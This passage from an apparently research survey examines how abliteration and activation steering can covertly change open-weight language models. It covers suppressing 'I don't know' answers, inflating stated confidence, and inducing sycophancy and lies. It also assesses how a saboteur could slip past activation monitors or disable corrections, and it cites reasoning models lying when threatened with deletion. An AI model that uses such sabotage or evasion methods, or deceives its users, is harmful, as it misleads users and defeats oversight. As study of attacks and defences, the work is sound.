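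The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. They were more optimistic even in weeks when the market fell. Each model also had to write a sentence criticizing its own decision. In these sentences, words of doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

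None of the models showed any skill at predicting the market, so the abliterated Qwen had become more confident without becoming more accurate, and its calibration got worse. Gemma became less confident, though only very slightly, which makes it hard to predict how removing refusal will affect another model's confidence.

These findings come from one task in one language, and the same person abliterated both models by a procedure that isn't fully public. Only the shift towards optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. The abliterated Gemma also came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct template. Someone who downloads an abliterated model may get side effects from the edit, careless packaging like this, or both.

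### How easily people would notice

Losing refusal is mainly a misuse risk, and anyone can usually detect it by asking a few harmful questions. If Llama 3 8B refuses 95% of harmful requests and each reply is independent, it will answer five in a row about once in 3 million tries. The abliterated version, which refuses 1%, will do so 95% of the time. This makes abliteration a poor tool for secret sabotage, at least when someone tests the model.

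Edited Llama 2 models are an exception. The edited 70B version complied with so few harmful requests under its default instructions that a short test could miss the change. A tester should therefore also try the model without those instructions.

The loss of truthfulness is much harder to see than the change in refusal. The thirteen models averaged about 50% on TruthfulQA before the edit and 3.2 points less afterwards. A tester who gave each version its own random set of questions would need about 2,000 questions per version to detect a gap of that size, since the standard error of the difference would then be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2000), or 1.6 points, half the gap. In these experiments, the obvious change in refusal gives testers a reason to look for the loss of truthfulness, but a saboteur would want to reduce truthfulness without changing refusal.

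## Experiments on admitting ignorance

Knowledge abstention is a better target for a saboteur than safety refusal. A model that no longer outputs "I don't know" may still refuse to help with crimes, so a few harmful test questions would probably not expose the change. Users would also have trouble noticing it, since they mostly ask about things they don't already know.

### Features for known and unknown names

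Ferrando and colleagues, who ran the Wilson Brown experiment, first sorted names by how well Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. They took the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about each, such as a film's director. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. A lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group, but they needed only a rough division.

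They then looked at the model's activations on the last token of each name, using sparse autoencoders that Google had already published. For each feature they computed a score:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

Each feature's score was the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names, so a feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.55. The researchers scored features separately on players, films, cities and songs, then picked the one with the highest minimum score across the four, so that a feature that worked only for films would not be chosen. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction. The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-name feature on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

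Neither feature is a perfect detector. In the smaller Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters), the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-name feature was active for 6%.

For the steering experiments, the researchers used 100 questions about unknown names and counted stock phrases of abstention in the answers. Gemma 2 2B declined some of the questions without steering, and nearly all of them when the researchers raised the unknown-name feature. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights, with the same kind of edit that abliteration uses, caused the large drop in abstention mentioned earlier, and raising the known-name feature caused the slight drop. The larger Gemma 2 9B followed the same pattern with smaller effects. Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the questions without steering. Removing its unknown-name direction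 lowered abstention, but raising its known-name feature did not.

The most effective way to make these models bluff was therefore a permanent edit, which anyone who redistributes an open-weight model could make. The edit also doesn't require a dictionary of features for the exact model being edited. Ferrando and colleagues found their Gemma features in the base model, which has not yet been trained to chat, and the same features still controlled the chat model.

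The way the model looks up facts partly explains this. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, fetch facts about a name. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for famous names, and raising the known-name feature increased it for obscure ones. Steering the model in the second way makes it look up facts that it doesn't have.

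Asking such a model whether it is sure may not help. The researchers asked Gemma, as a yes-or-no question, whether it was sure it knew a particular name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature pushed it slightly further.

### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model declines to answer by default because some features are active for any question and push it to say that it lacks the information. When a question mentions something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known things become active and suppress this default. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so Claude says it doesn't know who he is.

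The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude claimed that he plays chess. Inhibiting the features for unknown names or for being unable to answer had the same effect. They report that this happened "quite consistently", but they give no rate and Batkin is a single example. They changed groups of related features, whereas Ferrando and colleagues raised one at a time, which may be why familiarity had so much more effect in Claude than in Gemma.

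The same failure also happens without tampering. Claude sometimes recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and recognising the name can be enough to suppress the default. Claude then makes up a plausible answer.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The account that the model declines to answer by default is probably broadly right, but other mechanisms may also lead it to decline.

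### Pushing a feature beyond its natural range

Steering can change a behaviour through a feature that the model hardly uses for that behaviour. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this had happened with the two Gemma features. Their tests depend on a feature's natural range, meaning its values on ordinary inputs without intervention.

Che and Li first repeated the original steering on 400 new questions about unknown names. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, with increases of 42 to 52 percentage points for each kind of name. The effect is strong but weaker than the original "almost 100%". Much of the gap comes from how abstentions were counted. When Che and Li searched the same answers for stock phrases, as the original experiment had, they got 92%. Their 79% comes from an AI judge that read each whole answer and didn't count it as abstention if it also contained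 a real answer.

Next, they set the unknown-name feature on the last token of the name to one of two values, using another 400 questions. The first value was near the top of the natural range, higher than about 95% of the values they had seen without interference. The second was the value reached by the original steering, nearly four times the highest value on any unedited question.

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions on which the model abstained |
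|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| High but natural | 38.5% |
| Far beyond the natural range | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The extreme value raised it by 12 points. These two results can be compared fairly because only the size of the intervention differs. The 46 points from the original steering are not directly comparable with the 1.5, because that steering also changed the tokens after the name.

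A test like this could come out negative simply because edits to one token are too weak to change the model's behavior. To check this, Che and Li set a refusal direction to a natural value in the same model, and refusals rose by 29 points.

The known-name feature did no better in a test with two names for the same thing. Gemma answers questions about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when they use its full name than when they use the rarer "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's entire internal state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The internal state at the name therefore contains what the model uses to recall these facts, but the known-name feature carries almost none of it.

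### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li also measured how much a signal can account for the natural difference in abstention between known and unknown names. They matched questions about known names with questions of the same type about unknown ones. Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the known names and 58.1% of the unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 points.

Installation copies a signal's value from a question about an unknown name into the matched question about a known name. If the signal is enough to produce abstention, the model should then abstain about as often as it does for unknown names. Installing the unknown-name feature's value raised abstention by 3.4 points, which is 12% of the natural 27.7-point difference between unknown and known names. Installing the known-name feature's value produced 5% of that difference.

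Removal copies the value the other way, from the known name to the unknown one. If the model relies on the signal, it should then abstain less. A saboteur would care about this direction because it makes the model answer questions it would have declined.

The rescue experiment tests whether an earlier change in the model affects abstention through the signal. The researchers make a change that lowers abstention, leave it in place, and restore the signal to its natural value at a later point in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier change reduced abstentions from 299 to 249 out of 400, and restoring the signal raised them to 262. This reversed 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, or 0.26 of the effect, so most of the effect must not have passed through the signal.

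The table gives all three results as fractions of a full effect. Besides the two features, Che and Li tested plain differences between the averages for known and unknown names. As an example of a successful result, they also included 147 features that together track whether a subject is singular or plural.

| Signal | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
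| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference of averages | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of averages | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The results for the two single features are imprecise because there were only 148 pairs of questions for Gemma. None of the four results differs clearly from zero, but the unknown-name feature could still account for up to about a third of the natural difference. The data rule out either feature accounting for most of it.

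The results for the differences of averages are inconsistent across models. In Llama, installing the natural value raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, but removing it from unknown names lowered abstention only from 75% to 72%. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. Che and Li suggest that later parts of a model may compensate for what an edit at one point removes, which could make removal look weaker than it is. This could explain the Llama result, but it doesn't explain why Gemma doesn't compensate in the same way.

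### Control without a correct explanation

These results count against explaining abstention with a single feature. But a saboteur only needs to control abstention, and the original steering changes Gemma's behaviour whether or not the model normally uses the feature.

Such a large change is easy to detect, though. In Che and Li's experiment, all 400 extreme values were higher than any value on the unedited questions, so a simple alarm on that feature would have caught every one without a false alarm. But the defender would need to be monitoring the right feature in the running system, and an employee who controls the serving software might be able to switch the alarm off.

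Less extreme changes can also work. Che and Li changed the models' behaviour along difference-of-averages directions, using values copied from ordinary questions. Llama then declined questions about things it knew 40 percentage points more often, and Gemma declined questions about things it didn't know 17 points less often. An alarm for oversized values along these directions would not have gone off. A more thorough monitor might still detect the change, because a natural value along one direction can combine unnaturally with the rest of the activations.

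Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights doesn't create an oversized value either, because it only takes something away. Of the edits Ferrando and colleagues tested, this one lowered abstention the most. The argument that abnormal activations will reveal a saboteur is therefore much stronger when the saboteur makes the model decline to answer than when they make it bluff, which is more dangerous.

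### Good detection, poor control

Finding a signal for missing knowledge is much easier than finding one that controls how the model responds to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly using the model's activations, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

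Most attempts to control the model using signals that detected invented names failed. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but greatly amplifying it didn't make the model decline more often, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real things. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished invented names from real ones changed nothing. Adding the difference of averages, which detected invented names perfectly, made the model fabricate more.

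The feature had no effect, whereas Ferrando and colleagues got nearly complete abstention by amplifying a different feature in the same model. The two groups also amplified their features differently, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that a feature's label is a poor guide to what amplifying that feature will do.

The researchers trace the failure to how the model chooses its next word. For "Norlandia", the activations near the end of the model gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%, because the model was about to repeat the name. The signal that the place is invented was small by comparison, and it pushed the model slightly towards the openings of made-up answers. Its cosine similarity with a direction for declining to answer was 0.12, so the two were nearly perpendicular.

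A mixture of the two directions worked better. With it, Gemma declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of questions about plausible ones like the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things.

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger and newer model. The best feature separated known from unknown names reasonably well, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but steering it did not change when the model declined to answer. Similarly, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that ablating single SAE features has a negligible effect on whether answers are correct.

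Ablating 200 features at once, about 0.3% of Vicentino's dictionary, had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random features. But a check of the answers by another AI model showed that Qwen had simply started making more things up, so the effect doesn't demonstrate control over when the model admits ignorance. On names it was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

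The remaining responses, presumably mostly abstentions, fell only from 30% to 23%, so about half of the new wrong answers correspond to lost correct ones. A saboteur would prefer a change that affects only questions the model can't answer, because ordinary benchmarks measure the loss of correct answers. But the model answered only 8% correctly to start with, so losing all of those would lower its score on questions like these by only 8 points.

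### Is bluffing harder than declining?

Ferrando and colleagues' steering results suggest that it is easier to make a model decline than bluff. One reason is that Gemma 2 2B abstained on only about a third of the questions about unknown names in Che and Li's first experiment, so steering could raise abstention by 67 points but lower it by at most 33. Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate had much more room to fall, but raising the model's known-name feature still didn't lower it. Che and Li's direction for the same model also had uneven effects. Steering one way added 40 points of abstention, while steering the other way removed 3.

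Other experiments suggest the opposite, that models are easier to steer toward bluffing than toward admitting ignorance. Anthropic made Claude bluff about Michael Batkin, a person it didn't know, apparently without difficulty. In Gemma, Che and Li used a steering vector computed as the difference between average activations. It lowered abstention on unknown names by 17 points but raised it on known names by only 7.

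The clearest counterexample comes from Galeone and colleagues. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, declined all 15 of their questions about invented things. When they pushed it away from declining, it made up answers to 12 of them (80%) and still answered all 15 questions about real things as before. This is close to the selective change that a saboteur would want. With only 15 questions of each kind, though, the true rate of made-up answers could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, and the change could still damage almost one in five answers about real things.

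Perhaps a single narrow intervention is usually enough to make a model decline, but often not enough to stop it from declining. If several parts of a model carry the information that a name is unfamiliar, the model can still decline when one of them is suppressed. The refusal direction that Che and Li used as a control behaved this way. Zeroing it at one token in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it everywhere lowered them by 45. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights also applies everywhere, and it worked in all three models that Ferrando and colleagues tested.

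Bluffing may also become harder to cause in larger models. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B version, and Galeone and colleagues found that the 9B model resisted their steering as well. Vicentino found no effect from a single feature in a model with 27 billion parameters. However, these studies used different methods on a handful of models, and the one commercial model in the group bluffed readily, so the trend is weak evidence of safety.

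Every attacker also has to find the right steering strength for each model, which Galeone and colleagues found varied widely. Steering too strongly can garble the text or, less noticeably, introduce new falsehoods, even when the aim is honesty. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-name feature for a question about the basketball player Leo Barnhorst, moderate steering made Gemma say it had no information, but at some higher strengths it called him a soccer player or changed his name.

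### Questions about pictures

Models that answer questions about images can also lack the information they need, for instance when asked about an object that isn't in the picture. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such models abstain more appropriately. It looked for SAE features that were more active when a model correctly abstained, and for others that were more active when it correctly answered. It then increased the activations of the first group and decreased those of the second while the model processed the question.

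On one test, steering LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) with SAE features raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained from 33% to 50%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering with an ordinary direction did nearly as well, so the SAE's readable features added little control. The method worked better for text-only mathematics in Qwen3.5-2B, where correct abstention rose from 71% to 88% and accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 2 points.

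The gains depended on why a question was unanswerable. They were largest when the question didn't fit the picture or the answer options didn't fit the question. When the right answer was merely missing from the options, LLaVA's abstention rose only from 32% to 41%, while several methods that simply reject low-confidence answers reached about 80%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal governs abstention. Someone who wanted to suppress it would probably have to do so separately for each kind of ignorance. But if they suppressed only one kind, the model would still admit ignorance in other cases, so its users would have less reason to suspect tampering.

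Hasanov and colleagues warn that others could invert the method to suppress caution, or strengthen it until the model refuses legitimate questions, which could serve as censorship. They didn't test either kind of misuse. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* reports that, in large vision-language models, pushing activations along a "faithful" direction reduced invented content and pushing them along a "hallucinatory" direction increased it.

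The best-performing version of *Dr. No* uses conditional steering: it pushes harder toward abstention when the model's own abstention features are already active. This limits needless refusals on answerable questions. An inverted version would suppress abstention mainly when the model was about to abstain and leave its other answers mostly unchanged. Nobody in these experiments built the inverted version, and the weak results from removing abstention in Llama are a reason to doubt that it would work in every model.

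## Experiments on stated confidence and false answers

A saboteur could change only how confident a model sounds, without changing its answers. People use stated confidence to decide which answers to check, so they would miss more of the model's mistakes if it always sounded certain.

### Being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar tested this kind of control in three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used mathematics problems (MATH), general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), MMLU and TruthfulQA.

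To measure how likely a model was to be right, they had it answer each question 50 times and counted the correct answers. They then trained a simple predictor to estimate this success rate from the activations the model had computed before it began to answer. In Qwen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rates. They trained another predictor for stated confidence, using prompts that asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. The two predictors used the nearly perpendicular directions mentioned earlier.

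Single directions can be perpendicular even when the two properties overlap elsewhere in the activations, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as the 79 degrees between random groups of that size.

They steered with the difference between the averages for high and low ratings, computed question by question so that differences in topic and difficulty would cancel out. The table shows average stated confidence, in percent, under the strongest downward steering, no steering and the strongest upward steering.

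| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 / 64.7 / 99.0 | 34.5 / 56.2 / 94.5 | 24.0 / 54.2 / 92.6 | 25.8 / 60.0 / 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 / 45.3 / 85.8 | 17.8 / 48.1 / 87.7 | 38.7 / 51.8 / 85.9 | 18.9 / 48.5 / 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3 / 66.0 / 92.5 | 45.5 / 60.6 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 60.2 / 64.1 | 62.2 / 66.6 / 77.0 |

Steering could set Mistral's stated confidence on mathematics anywhere from 23% to 99%. Qwen's confidence on general knowledge was much harder to change. A vector computed from mathematics alone also worked on other subjects, raising Llama's confidence on MMLU from 19% to 76%. However, Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU was 19% in this experiment and 49% in another, so the shifts are more reliable than the exact levels.

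These were all base models. When Miao and Ungar applied the same vectors to the chat versions, they found much less room to inflate confidence. The Qwen and Llama chat models already stated about 88% confidence on average, and upward steering raised this to 99% and 96%, respectively. Mistral's chat model went from 63% to 90%.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B expressed confidence in 97.5% of its mathematics answers. This left even less room to make the model sound more confident, since only the remaining 2.5% could be changed.

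Steering downward had far more effect on the chat models. Llama's stated confidence fell from 88% to 11%, and Qwen's to 39%. A saboteur might prefer to lower confidence in some settings. For instance, if a company sends every low-confidence answer to a human reviewer, the reviewers would have to check nearly everything.

### Answering and rating in the same reply

In the experiments above, the steered model only rated its confidence. It answered the questions in separate runs without steering, so steering could not have affected its accuracy. The loss of accuracy mentioned earlier came from having a model answer and rate its confidence in the same reply, and Miao and Ungar don't quantify that loss in their main results.

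They explain this by a change in how the directions for confidence and accuracy relate. The cosine between the two was up to +0.26 when the model only rated itself, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. These cosines are larger in magnitude than the 0.04 for the trained predictors because these directions are differences of averages. At a cosine of −0.63, pushing an activation 10 units towards sounding sure also moves it 6.3 units towards being wrong.

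Their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model worked on the problem while being steered. An operator would avoid the loss by steering only after the answer was complete, as Li and colleagues did when they corrected overconfidence.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured the loss in three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and tend to check the same answer many times. They proposed an answer about eight times per problem, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer.

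The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after these proposals and computed a direction from the high and low ratings. Steering upward raised the ratings by only 0.9 to 1.2 points, since the models again had little room to sound more confident. Steering downward lowered them by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

Steering also changed how much the models checked their work. When the researchers began steering partway through the reasoning, raising confidence removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average. Lowering it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens, which would make replies slower and more expensive.

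Gentle upward steering from the start shortened the reasoning by 8 to 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, averaged over five tests. The loss was larger on hard problems. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, though some of that drop may be chance because AIME has only 30 problems. Delaying the steering until the model had done its early reasoning kept the average loss to 0.7 points or less, which would be easy to miss on a benchmark.

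As with refusal, steering along one direction could affect behavior associated with a nearly perpendicular one. The confidence direction had an average cosine of only 0.03 with a direction for committing to an answer, yet steering along it changed the model's tendency to commit about as much. Steering along the commitment direction, however, had little effect on stated confidence.

### Where a model stores its confidence

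*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B mostly assesses its confidence while answering, rather than only when someone asks. It stores the assessment just after the end of its answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

Steering at that point raised or lowered the ratings, but steering one token later or just before the answer began had no effect. The researchers also copied activations between questions. When they copied the stored assessment from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, Gemma's rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

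The model stores its assessment after the answer is already there, which helps explain how someone could change confidence without changing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activation shifts from their interventions stayed within the natural variation between questions. A monitor that flags unusually large activations would have caught the extreme steering of the unknown-name feature, but it might miss these shifts.

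A defender might instead compare the model's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. But in Gemma, several measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, compared with 38% for the stored activations. Since the two often disagree even in an unaltered model, a disagreement would be weak evidence of tampering.

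### What an accuracy benchmark misses

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers.

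Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and states 65% confidence every time. All the answers fall into one group, so its calibration error is |60 − 65| = 5 points. Someone then steers it to state 95% every time without changing any answers. An accuracy benchmark still gives it 60%, but its calibration error rises to |60 − 95| = 35 points.

If an office checked every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, its staff would check all 1,000 answers before the change and could catch the 400 mistakes, but they would check no answers after it.

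Inflated confidence is hard to notice if nobody scores it, but a tester who records the model's confidence would find it quickly. With 100 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points, so a 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy would stand out. A tester with a trusted copy of the original model could compare the two models' confidence ratings without knowing the right answers.

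Tampering can make a model's stated confidence less useful without changing its calibration error. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 500 questions and gets 450 right, and states 30% on another 500 and gets 150 right. Its calibration error is zero. If someone makes it state 60% on every question, it still gets 600 of the 1,000 right, so its calibration error is still zero, but users can no longer tell which answers to check.

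The Brier score does reflect this change, rising from 0.15 to 0.24 in this example. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a higher score is worse.

### Running a correction backwards

To fix overconfidence, researchers have to find its cause, and an attacker could use the same knowledge. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

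The researchers took cases in which a model was confidently wrong, replaced its answer with the correct one and looked for those where this made its confidence collapse. They then traced the components responsible for the difference. Removing 3,000 of the network's more than half a million internal connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three question sets.

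Zhao and colleagues found that inserting a correct answer lowered the model's preference for high confidence ratings, and that inserting a plausible wrong answer lowered it nearly as much. The components seem to make the model confident in whatever it said itself, whether or not it is true.

The researchers then weakened the effect of the ten most important components while the model gave its rating. The table shows the calibration error before and after the best correction in each case, on a scale where 0.10 equals 10 points. PopQA contains questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and NQOpen contains questions that people typed into Google.

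| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.11 | not tested |

Llama's calibration error of 0.02 on PopQA is less impressive than it looks. It came from replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages, which gave a Brier score of 0.161. A milder correction had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.146. The stronger correction may have made the ratings more alike, as in the example where the model states 60% every time.

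Zhao and colleagues only lowered confidence. Their milder correction subtracts a vector from the components' outputs. Adding the vector instead would probably raise confidence, since the directions found by Miao and Ungar, Kumaran and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues can all be used to raise or lower it. But nobody has shown how far confidence could be raised this way before the model produced nonsense, or whether it would rise more for wrong answers than for right ones. Some confidence vectors may also have little effect, as Li and colleagues found with plain steering.

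Miao and Ungar's own correction might be more useful to an attacker because it treats each question differently. It reads the model's internal prediction of whether its answer will be right and steers its stated confidence to match. On MATH, this cut calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. In principle, the same method could steer towards a false target, such as high confidence when the model is likely to be wrong, though they didn't test this.

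A simpler form of sabotage is to switch off a correction. If a company ran Llama with Zhao and colleagues' correction, an employee who disabled it could raise the calibration error on PopQA from 0.02 back to 0.57. Checking the file hash would not detect this. Chat models are already so overconfident that saboteurs now have little room to make them sound surer, but successful corrections would give them more.

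Steering adds little, though, if the aim is just to change a number, because someone who controls the serving software could replace "65%" with "95%" in the finished text. Ordinary statistical recalibration also rescales the ratings afterwards, and it reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008 without touching the model's activations. But steering can also change the wording. Cheng and colleagues found that their models phrased proposals more firmly when steered upward and more doubtfully when steered downward.

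### Inclined to invent, but not what to invent

Making a model state more falsehoods is a more direct attack on truthfulness. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that steering can affect how truthfully a model answers. That year, Kenneth Li and four co-authors introduced inference-time intervention, which pushes a model's activations towards truthful answers while it runs. Also in 2023, Wang and Shu described a "Trojan activation attack", which uses harmful steering vectors to undo a model's safety training, with truthfulness among its targets.

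More recent measurements show that steering works much better for some kinds of falsehood than for others. Bas and Novak found that flattering the user and inventing facts were among the most steerable of the 50 behaviours they tested. For misaligned behaviours as a group, steering scored 71 out of 100, compared with 69 for instructing the model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51, compared with 89 for instructions.

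Their explanation is that steering changes a model's general inclinations but can't supply facts. A vector can make the model more likely to invent things, but adding a "Marie Curie" vector doesn't make it recall her biography. If this is right, a saboteur could use steering to make a model less reliable but would struggle to make it repeat one chosen lie, such as a false claim about a particular company. The lost reliability could still be enough to ruin a competitor's product, but steering would be poorly suited to propaganda.

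Finding a vector that works also takes trial and error. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between a vector's effectiveness and the size of the difference between the two sets of activations, although they had expected larger differences to help. Stronger steering didn't reliably help either, since most effects peaked at a modest strength. Weaker steering may do little damage to other abilities, since *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically below 5% on MMLU and TriviaQA.

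### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to change it in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They gave each model 300 philosophical questions along with a user's opinion and measured how often it chose the answer the user favoured. Without steering, Gemma chose that answer 60% of the time and Qwen 84%.

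Most of their vectors came from a public library of roles, such as "skeptic" and "peacekeeper", that other researchers had computed from models playing those parts. The vectors for critical roles reduced agreement. On Gemma, the skeptic vector lowered it by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a vector specifically for sycophancy (8.9). In a small test with the skeptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the correct answer to all 16 true and false claims, so the vectors didn't make it deny facts.

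Vectors for agreeable roles did not reliably do the opposite. On Gemma, steering towards the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator roles had small and inconsistent effects. On Qwen, strong steering towards the pacifist role made the model repeat one phrase over and over.

This may not contradict Bas and Novak's finding that sycophancy is easy to increase, because they computed their vector from examples of sycophancy itself, while Kelkar and colleagues used roles that merely sounded agreeable. Qwen was also already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase. Even random vectors reduced Qwen's agreement on average, so part of the measured effect may be unrelated to what the vectors represent.

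### Lying about what the model knows

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lying mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a direction from 200 pairs of prompts that asked for either the truth or a lie, and then steered the model after telling it to lie. Without steering, it still answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering towards honesty raised this to 60%, and steering away from honesty lowered it to zero.

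They also measured the effect on general ability:

| Steering | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards lying, half strength | 57.1% |
| None | 61.3% |
| Towards honesty, half strength | 59.4% |
| Towards honesty, full strength | 59.7% |

Steering towards lying eliminated all honest answers only at full strength, and the table has no MMLU score for that setting. We therefore don't know how much ability the model would lose under complete control. The 4.2-point drop is also hard to interpret because a wrong answer could mean that the model had lost some ability or that it was lying.

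Accuracy dropped only from 61% to 57%, though, and a model that lied whenever it could would do far worse. Secret sabotage would require a model that lies without being asked, but the vector seems only to make the model better at following an instruction to lie.

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) provoked lies from reasoning models, for example by threatening to delete a model if it told the truth. They computed steering vectors from the models' activations, then applied them under neutral prompts. They report a 40% success rate in producing deception that fitted the context, without prompting the models to deceive. The method is unreliable, but it could still be useful to a saboteur who doesn't need every answer to be false.

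Anyone who could read the model's reasoning would often be able to spot lies of this kind. Wang and colleagues count something as strategic deception only if the reasoning acknowledges the truth and explains why a falsehood would serve the goal better. Users who see only the final answer would not see these signs.

Steered lies may also be easier to detect from a model's activations than invented answers. Huan and colleagues compared activations and found that honest mistakes resembled true answers more than lies did. A lie detector that relies on activations might therefore miss a model that someone has steered to invent confident answers when it lacks the information.

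An operator might want a model to lie for profit, so Huan and colleagues also had the model play a salesperson talking to a simulated buyer. They scored each conversation for honesty and for sales. Changing the salesperson's instructions gave a range of trade-offs between honesty and sales. Steering towards dishonesty improved on these only at the most dishonest extreme, where it increased sales further. Steering towards honesty gave better trade-offs than instructions alone.

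The researchers found separate directions for stating falsehoods and for leaving out important information. In one test, they told the model to be a malicious liar and to comment on a user's slightly burnt, bad-tasting cake. The model claimed that everyone who had tasted the cake had died when steered towards stating falsehoods, but just called the flavour interesting when steered towards omission. A fact-checker would catch the first reply immediately but find no false claim in the second.

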